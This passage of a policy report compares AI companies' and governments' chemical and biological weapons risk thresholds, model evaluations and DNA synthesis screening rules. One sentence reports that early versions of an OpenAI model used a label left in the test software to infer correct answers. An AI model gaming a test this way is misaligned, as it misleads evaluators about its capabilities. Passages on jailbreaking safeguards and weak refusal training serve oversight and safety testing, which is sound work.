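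Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. An outside review of the published evidence agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but criticised how Anthropic had decided this. Anthropic relied mostly on experts who worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgment and expert-quality ideas, and could not reliably identify when its own technical advice was sound. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part. A small number is hard to avoid because CB-2 depends on whether a model can substitute for a world-leading specialist, and people who can judge that are almost as scarce as the specialists.

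The reviewers also doubted one of the automated tests. Human participants had two to three hours for a design task, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a fixed amount of text that would have cost a customer $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing time, so the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 could do. The reviewers wanted Anthropic to raise the text limit or show how the score changed with it. They also found no new automated test for CB-2 since late May.

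The reviewers' strongest complaint was that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check for chemical and biological weapons risk, although it had given outside organisations a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine other risks, such as the danger of a model acting on its own. The reviewers had only the public evidence. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's conclusion follows from what it published, but they could not know whether the unpublished results also supported that conclusion. They suggested that Anthropic give an outside assessor all the data and let the assessor publish a conclusion without revealing sensitive details.

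Anthropic has made more measurable progress on testing its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, nearly three months early, with an automated system. It compared the system with the bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September. Anthropic again judged its own success, but it had set the deadline and the standard in advance.

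Anthropic can also act without any threshold. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed the language that implied it would pause when risks were too high, though version 3.1 had since made clear that it remained free to pause. In August, Zvi had predicted that leading developers would respond to obvious danger even if a model had not technically crossed a threshold, and would find a way around a threshold when crossing it seemed harmless. If Zvi is right, Anthropic's actions will depend more on its judgment at the time than on its thresholds, so outsiders can learn less from the thresholds about what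 it will do.

### Intermediate warning levels

The protections for Mythos 5 prompted a proposal, published online in 2026, to add warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic had applied the protections before it thought the model had crossed CB-2, but its policy did not require it to. Under the proposal, a developer would keep the existing thresholds and also name smaller, measurable advances that require a response. It could measure, for example, how quickly people finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct the model.

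The main argument for the proposal is that the present rule makes it easier to conclude that a model has not crossed CB-2 than that it has. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could see a weapons project through, so to conclude that it has crossed the threshold, assessors need indirect evidence covering the whole project. A single missing or doubtful part is enough to conclude that it has not. This bias can arise even if every assessor is honest.

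A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a project needs five abilities and the developer has a test for each. Each test detects the ability in 80% of cases where the model has it, and gives a false alarm in 10% of cases where the model lacks it. The tests are independent.

| What the model can really do | Chance of passing all five tests | Chance of passing at least three |
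|---|---|---|
| All five abilities | 33% | 94% |
| Two of the five | Less than 0.1% | 18% |

A developer that waits for all five passes will miss a fully capable model two times out of three. A warning level at three passes would catch nearly all such models, but it would also raise a false alarm for almost one in five of the weaker ones. That false alarm rate would be too high if every warning stopped a release, but acceptable if a warning led to more expert testing, much as the National Academies' if-then strategy starts with an investigation.

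Anthropic has used a similar idea for other risks. In 2024 it turned its threshold for models that can operate and copy themselves without human help into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt Anthropic to run further tests and prepare safeguards faster. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests that earlier and more easily measured thresholds may be sensible for automated AI research. The policy has no equivalent between CB-1 and CB-2.

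The measurements that the proposal recommends come mostly from trials with people, which are slow, so they would be difficult to use in time. A developer would need faster measures for the warning and could keep the trials for the investigation that follows. It would also need some idea of how much each advance adds to the danger, or the warning level would be as arbitrary as the sixfold margin that Anthropic gave up in 2024.

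Publishing the levels is risky, because an attacker could use a detailed list of worrying advances to learn which ones matter most. Anthropic could publish the general rule and the required response, and show the details only to outside assessors. But then the public could not check whether Anthropic had followed the rule, which would work against the proposal's other aim of making these decisions easier for outsiders to follow.

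Warning levels also would not stop a company from changing its rules at a convenient moment, as critics believe happened with CB-2, and they would give it more definitions to revise. They would help most if the response gave someone outside the company part of the decision. An independent review of the unpublished evidence would be a good choice, since Anthropic's policy does not require one for weapons risks even when a model crosses CB-2.

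## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI was still using the definitions in version 2, from April 2025, when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with "severe harm", meaning an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests its major releases for an ability, and prepares safeguards against it, if the risk meets five criteria:

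- plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a way for the ability to lead to severe harm
- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for harm
- severe, meaning that a plausible threat model ends in harm on that scale
- net new, meaning that nobody could achieve the same result, at the same scale and cost, with older tools such as those of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that nobody has a feasible way to stop it

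OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself meet all five criteria. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. One reason was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings, so a danger can fall outside the strictest rules partly because it is hard to test. OpenAI also cited the physical obstacles, much as Anthropic did.

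OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category, although few chemical attacks would harm thousands of people. It prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be worse, and uses the results to rate the whole category. As with Anthropic, a low rating is therefore weaker evidence about chemical risk than about biological risk.

### High and Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means compared with what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI must protect a High model from theft during development and put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it.

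A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US government's most serious category. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a known or new biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, which it had not done as of April 2025.

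OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets a score for each in advance that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. It can add evidence that takes longer to gather, such as laboratory trials. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and recommends a rating. For a model rated High, the group also examines a report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The company's leaders then accept or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

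The weak point of OpenAI's framework is its requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and objected that nobody could tell how much assurance would be enough. Even with a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI sets a target for each safeguard internally, but the framework contains no figures that an outsider could check.

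OpenAI may also relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition constrains OpenAI less than the public announcement does, because almost any safeguard is more protective than none.

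### ChatGPT Agent and the precautionary rating

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI acknowledged having no "definitive evidence" that the model could give the kind of help the threshold describes, but it treated the launch as High and activated the safeguards.

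Anthropic had made much the same decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier, for a similar reason. A company that waited for proof that a model was dangerous could release it without safeguards.

But the rating becomes less informative, because "High" can now mean either that a model helps novices or that OpenAI cannot show that it doesn't. OpenAI also has no level between High and Critical, so ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra 16 months later have the same biological rating, however much the risk changed between them.

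### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, covers a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had given that rating in any category to the smaller, faster models in a family. Two months later, OpenAI gave its new model the same biological rating in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

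OpenAI used the same four tests for the High threshold both times. The tests cover laboratory problem-solving because OpenAI thinks tacit knowledge is one of the main obstacles for a novice. It based each threshold score on how well human experts did.

| Test | Threshold score | GPT-5.6 (best of the three models) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology test | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
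| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 84.1% (counting refusals as correct) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Both releases exceeded the threshold score on three of the four tests. But OpenAI suspects that the tests in the bottom two rows are saturated and may retire them. On the remaining two tests, both releases scored above the threshold on one and below it on the other. That is thin evidence for a rating, which OpenAI again called precautionary. OpenAI added that further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

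The last column matters because models now refuse many of the questions. The tacit knowledge test has 60 questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16, which OpenAI counted as correct to avoid underestimating the model. If the model could have answered only half of those 16 correctly, its score would have been 77%, just below the threshold score. OpenAI could find out how many it can answer by testing a version of the model without refusal training. OpenAI's framework calls for a version that rarely refuses, and the company used one for GPT-6 Astra's Critical tests.

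OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 models for Critical capability with three tests of biological design, and no model reached the threshold score on any of them. It then retired two of the tests and added three new ones. In one of the retired tests, early versions of a model had used a label left in the test software to work out how many answers were correct. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on that test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%, so the test was probably a poor measure of biological skill.

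GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests in the new set, most of which ask a model to predict the results of unpublished experiments. It came closest on the test OpenAI had kept from the earlier set, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The two previous models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, had scored almost the same on it, at 0.529 and 0.528. OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and described these thresholds as preliminary.

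These results are fairly good evidence that GPT-6 Astra could not enable an expert to design a new threat, since the tests are easier than open-ended design. They are weaker evidence about the other route to Critical, which is completing the whole process for a known threat. A model could do that without designing anything new, so it could reach Critical while failing all four tests.

### A Critical rating in cybersecurity

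GPT-6 Astra did reach Critical in cybersecurity, which OpenAI rates separately. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Neither ability implies that a model could help make a biological weapon.

The case does show how OpenAI responds when a model may have reached Critical. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company slowed its work partly because of this and partly because of a security incident. It paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It released GPT-6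 Astra with stronger safeguards on 3 September, less than four weeks after deciding the model might be Critical.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision. A Critical rating in biology could therefore also lead to a short pause and then a release, even though "halt further development" suggests a longer pause. It is harder to judge whether that would be safe in biology, because a software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but nobody can produce a vaccine for a new disease that quickly.

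### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated both models High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity; only Astra's rating for self-improvement was new.

An outside assessment supports the unchanged biological rating. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes compared with earlier models and no distinct jump in biological capability.

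It also found a weakness in the model's refusal training, one of OpenAI's two layers of protection. The other is a set of separate classifiers around the model. When SecureBio tested an early version with the classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused one set of harmful requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so users would probably have been blocked anyway. OpenAI's capability tests were not designed to find that kind of weakness.

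### The governance framework of May 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced another document, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks into three tiers. A Tier 1 model offers little advantage over a search engine, or gives experts minor help. Tier 2 repeats the definition of High, and Tier 3 that of Critical. OpenAI also says its practice has been to treat a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, as it did with ChatGPT Agent.

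The definition of harm is much broader than in the Preparedness Framework. It includes a model's material contribution to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would count, although it would be far below that framework's "severe harm". But because OpenAI kept the wording of High and Critical for the upper tiers, the broader definition does not make either tier easier to reach. It could still affect whether OpenAI judges the risk remaining after safeguards to be acceptable.

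### Google DeepMind's level and how the definitions compare

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In May 2025, its level for chemical and biological weapons applied to a model that could significantly assist "a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols". The help also had to substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the most critical threats, so the May wording may not be the exact rule now in force. The company applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level, and explicitly decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some domains.

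| Threshold | Actor | Kind of weapon | Baseline | Strength of help | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | Known chemical or biological | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables the person to create the threat | Misuse safeguards before release, and security during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Expert, or the model working alone | New threat, or a known biological one if the model works alone | None stated | Enables the expert, or does all the work | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
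| Google DeepMind, critical capability level (May 2025) | Someone with few resources | Any that could cause mass casualties | None stated | Significant help and a substantial increase in ability | Protections, some of them before the model reaches the level |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Individual or group with a basic technical background | Known chemical or biological | None stated | "Significantly help" | ASL-3 protections or better |
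| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team with good scientists | Novel, with harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Best AI of 2023 | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more kinds of use |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower thresholds are similar, but their upper thresholds could lead to very different decisions. In a hypothetical trial, teams of trained biologists attempt a harmless task that stands in for the hardest part of designing a new weapon. None of the 20 teams working alone succeed, compared with 14 of 20 teams working with a world-leading specialist and 5 of 20 using a new model.

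OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the model had enabled experts to do something they could not do before. It would then classify the model as Critical and have to halt its development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that a model with a 25% success rate does not functionally substitute for a specialist with a 70% success rate. The model would then be below CB-2, and Anthropic could release it with its existing protections. The trial would not show whether the model had reached Google DeepMind's May 2025 level, because it did not involve people with few resources.

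Companies have also used different cutoff scores for the same test. On SecureBio's virology test, Anthropic used the virologists' average score of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of the 80th-percentile score among virologists. Recent models score far above both, so the difference no longer affects any decision.

### Why companies agreed on help to novices

The Frontier Model Forum explains part of the agreement by comparing types of threshold. A limit on expected harm would be the most direct, but companies cannot estimate expected harm reliably. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but does not closely track danger. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because companies can test a model's capabilities, and those capabilities have some connection to harm.

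The focus is on novices because a chatbot supplies knowledge, which makes the most difference to people who lack it, and because far more people have a basic scientific education than have expertise in weapons. The Forum says all its members' thresholds concern help that closes the gap between people with limited scientific training and specialists. Novices are also easier to recruit for a trial than the few specialists who can judge a model against a threshold like CB-2.

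The agreement does not extend to people who already have training. In May 2025, Microsoft had a Medium level for a model that gives an expert some help with a known weapon, a case that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's thresholds directly cover. It used High for a model that gives meaningful help with a known weapon to a person of medium skill, such as someone with a science education, and Critical for one that makes a known weapon significantly easier for someone with low skills. A model that is High under OpenAI's framework might therefore be High or Critical under Microsoft's, depending on how much skill OpenAI's "novice" has.

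The similarity between the definitions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies read one another's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that its five criteria draw partly on Meta's framework and that its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. The Forum discussed the thresholds with people from universities and government, but most of the companies had already adopted the idea by then.

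### Models that anyone can download

These frameworks work best when a company runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI lists three grounds for believing that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a High model: the model resists attempts to get harmful help, monitoring catches misuse in time, or only trusted people have access. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, so they cannot monitor use, restrict access or withdraw the model later, and users can remove the refusal training. Protecting the weights from theft would also make no sense.

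A developer that applied OpenAI's standard to an open-weight model would therefore in practice have to withhold the weights of any model that reached High. OpenAI requires a new assessment before it releases a model's weights, even if it already offers the model as a service. For such a release, its testers are supposed to retrain the model as an attacker might, to find out what it could do without its protections.

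Meta, which has released the weights of many of its Llama models, also has thresholds for these weapons. It starts from an outcome rather than an ability, and asks how much a model would contribute to that outcome. One of its scenarios in May 2025 was that small groups with low or moderate skill gain enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological work.

Meta and Amazon compare their models with other tools that are currently available, while OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. The choice of baseline matters more for open-weight models, because they remain available permanently once released. Suppose that 10% of novices could complete a project with the tools of 2021, 25% with an open-weight model released last year, and 28% with a new one. The new model adds 18 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only three over the model people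 can already download, and a developer could call that smaller increase immaterial.

The three-point figure is the right one for a developer deciding whether its release would change anything, because withholding the new model would not remove the old one. The 18-point figure is more useful to a government deciding whether to strengthen the country's defences.

### Companies that grade themselves

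OpenAI writes the definitions, chooses the tests, sets the threshold scores and interprets the results, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The framework commits OpenAI to outside testing of a model's abilities only if the company thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders, and the company's top management can overrule it. According to the online critique of the framework, the security section in particular lacked accountability measures.

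*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that does this work in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Outsiders who rely on the company's ratings have no good way to tell whether its capacity to produce them has changed.

In OpenAI's defence, it has rated its models High when it could have argued that the evidence was inconclusive, and it publishes enough test results for readers to notice the weaknesses. Few outsiders could run the tests themselves, because some questions have to stay secret and the most informative versions of the models are too dangerous to share widely. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that an outside group can still test such versions and publish its conclusions.

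But SecureBio had only 18 days between first getting access to the model and delivering its final report, four days before the launch. Halfway through, it received updated versions of the model. OpenAI was free to disagree with the report, because no outside body has to approve the rating.

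## Thresholds in law and government policy

AI companies set thresholds by what a model can do, while governments have mostly used other criteria. Lawmakers in California and New York started from the size of a possible disaster. The White House's July 2026 research policy depends on the type of experiment, and its November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA depends on who is buying. The older Federal Select Agent Program uses a list of dangerous organisms and toxins. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has no overarching biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond that program, and Congress has given no agency broad authority over AI.

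### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set an early threshold based on computing power. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a biological design tool can be powerful even if it is fairly small.

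The order also required DHS to study how AI might help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The department's WMD office finished the report in April 2024 and published it that June, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The report made recommendations but set no rules. The office warned that wide access to AI might improve attackers' ability "to conceptualize and conduct" such attacks, in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, told GZERO Media in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would "lower barriers to entry for all actors", but that the aim was to limit the dangers without losing the scientific benefits.

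President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting threshold. Congress has since broken up the office that wrote the report. Some other work begun under the order lasted longer. The National Academies published their study of AI and biology two months after the revocation, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's (OSTP's) *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), a set of rules on DNA orders, was not replaced until November 2026.

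### California's line at 50 casualties

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill on the most powerful AI models in 2024. He then convened a group of experts to work out a better approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and signed a new bill in September 2025.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A risk involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons meets this definition only if the model would give "expert-level assistance" to someone who makes or releases one.

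OpenAI's governance framework uses a threshold similar to California's, far below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or the disaster on the scale of COVID in Anthropic's CB-2. California's definition also includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which both companies had left out of their main thresholds.

The figure of 50 measures only the harm, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide when to act. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack with 60 casualties from 1% to 1.2%. The legislature left open whether that increase is a "material" risk. "Expert-level" is also a demanding standard. A model that helps a novice a good deal, but less well than an expert would, might reach OpenAI's High threshold and still fall outside the legal definition.

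California's definition excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form, but only if the source is something other than a general-purpose AI model. This settles one argument about baselines, since a developer can't call its model harmless on the grounds that last year's models gave the same answers. It is less clear how the exclusion applies when a chatbot combines scattered public facts into something useful that wasn't already available.

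The main duties fall on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains its capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Employees who assess these risks can report serious dangers to the authorities, and the company may not punish them for it.

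California's law makes a company's thresholds binding but leaves the company to set them. The state could fine Anthropic for ignoring its rule on models that "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, but not for choosing that wording over "significantly help". This gives companies a reason to write vague or modest frameworks, because strict commitments are easier to break. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, so Anthropic's brief explanation of its CB-2 revision might well have been enough.

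The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" company. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For weapons, an incident counts only if a catastrophic risk has resulted in harm, so a company that stops someone seeking help with a weapon does not have to report the attempt under this rule. California will therefore learn little from the reports about how often people try, which is the figure risk assessors most lack.

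### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its threshold at 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In 2026 the legislature replaced that text with one much closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's legal guide *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to another legal guide, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

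The remaining differences are mostly about enforcement. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* creates an office in the state's financial regulator that large developers must pay for. These developers may not operate a covered model in New York without filing a statement with the office that identifies their owners and contacts. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research on AI.

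The European Union's AI Act regulates the same models. It requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, though companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act. Most of the leading American developers signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused.

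The code's definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers models that make it significantly easier for malicious people to start work on such a weapon, which resembles the companies' thresholds for novices. It also covers models that significantly increase the damage these people could do, which resembles the companies' thresholds for experts. The definition has no casualty figure and, unlike the companies' weapons thresholds, covers accidents.

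| | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 calculations | More than 10^26 calculations | More than 10^25, as a presumption |
| Revenue for the fullest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | No minimum |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Same as California | No figure |
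| Time to report an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing it or having good reason to believe it | 10 days for a death, and from two to 15 for other harms |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Companies that sign the European code must define risk tiers by what a model can do, include at least one tier that their models have not yet reached, and explain which tiers they consider acceptable. Before release, they must send a report to the EU's AI Office, and they normally have to bring in independent evaluators. The American laws only require a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators. European officials could also object to a company's choice of thresholds, while California's attorney general can only enforce the thresholds that a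 company has chosen.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety frameworks. Such laws are poorly suited to biological design tools because the American definitions cover only models with broad training data and general uses. A model trained only on DNA falls outside them, however powerful it is. Biden's executive order had set its lower threshold for such models.

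### Research that the government will not fund

On 20 July 2026 the White House science office issued a policy on dangerous biological research. It replaced 2024 rules that relied partly on lists with what officials call a risk-based approach.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This category covers research that aims for, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful, and that could cause significant harm to society, for example to public health, farming or the economy. Work that might produce one of these outcomes counts as "potential" gain-of-function research, and agencies can fund it only after an independent panel has reviewed it.

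Officials also tried to say how likely an outcome must be before it counts. Experts in the field would have to expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Two experts could still disagree about whether 2% is trivial, but no company threshold described so far puts even a rough probability on its key terms.

The policy treats computer work differently. It does not prohibit a university team from using AI to design a new version of a virus, even if the result is a novel agent, unless someone from an "entity of concern", such as an institution in a listed country, takes part. If the team then proposes to make the virus, and the virus would meet the definition, the funding ban applies. The science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life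 sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) identified this as the policy's main step on AI. The arrangement partly resembles the National Academies' if-then strategy, but the policy names no developments that would require the group to act.

There are good reasons to draw the line between designing and making, because a computer file cannot by itself make anyone ill and a ban on design would also restrict a great deal of vaccine and drug research. But a file is much easier to copy than a virus, and the policy's own definition of societal harm includes dangerous information. The ban works through grants, so the government can use it to stop the original team from building its design with public money, but not to stop someone who has private funding and a copy of the file. The officials who wrote the policy acknowledged that Congress would have to act before the government could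 end all such research.

Those who take federal money and break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. A researcher whose project may have crossed the threshold must stop work immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

### Who may buy synthetic DNA

Many biologists order DNA by sending a sequence as text to a company that makes the molecule. Screening means checking the sequence for signs of danger and verifying the customer's identity.

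This is a control on physical production. Like the lapsed rules on chemical facilities, it limits access to materials but not to knowledge. It therefore complements the safeguards on AI models, because it applies whether a customer got help from a chatbot, a downloaded model or a textbook. However, sequences designed with AI have exposed limits in the tools that suppliers use for screening.

Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids began screening orders voluntarily in the mid-2000s. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and government. The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding but relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to the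 health department's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (ASPR). The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

Under the new rules, anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening systems itself. Suppliers must screen all but the shortest orders with a NIST-verified system. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

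The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks, welcomed the change. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the independent testing and the rule that benchtop machines must refuse jobs that no verified system has approved. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who violates it can lose five years of federal funding, and the violation can count against their whole institution.

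The screening rule's weakness is that it depends on where a buyer's money comes from, which has little to do with how dangerous an order is. It doesn't cover private laboratories and companies, so suppliers that serve only them gain nothing by paying for screening. The executive branch tied the rule to grants because it can attach conditions to them without a new law. NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills so that every supplier has to screen every customer.

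That proposal has unusually wide support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for compulsory screening in June 2026, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies gave up little by signing, because the rules would apply to another industry's product. The DNA makers' support is more significant because they would have to do the screening, though responsible firms would also benefit if careless rivals had to meet the same costs.

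Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that tying screening to the American market could also spread it to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American standards. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules.

### What government testers have published

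Britain's AI Security Institute has published the most about chemistry and biology. In May 2024 it reported that several chatbots had answered more than 600 private, expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it found that the best models had overtaken people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. It also found that novices with a model were almost five times as likely as novices with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for one difficult task. Like the planning trials run by companies, this comparison measured written work rather than laboratory performance.

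The British institute also tests safeguards. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. This is a large improvement, but seven hours is not long for a determined attacker.

The US AI Safety Institute has published less than its British counterpart. In late 2024 the two jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biological research tasks, among others, and described the results as preliminary. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to focus on demonstrable risks, including biosecurity and chemical weapons. Its public evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September included general science questions but did not test how much the models would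 help with a weapon.

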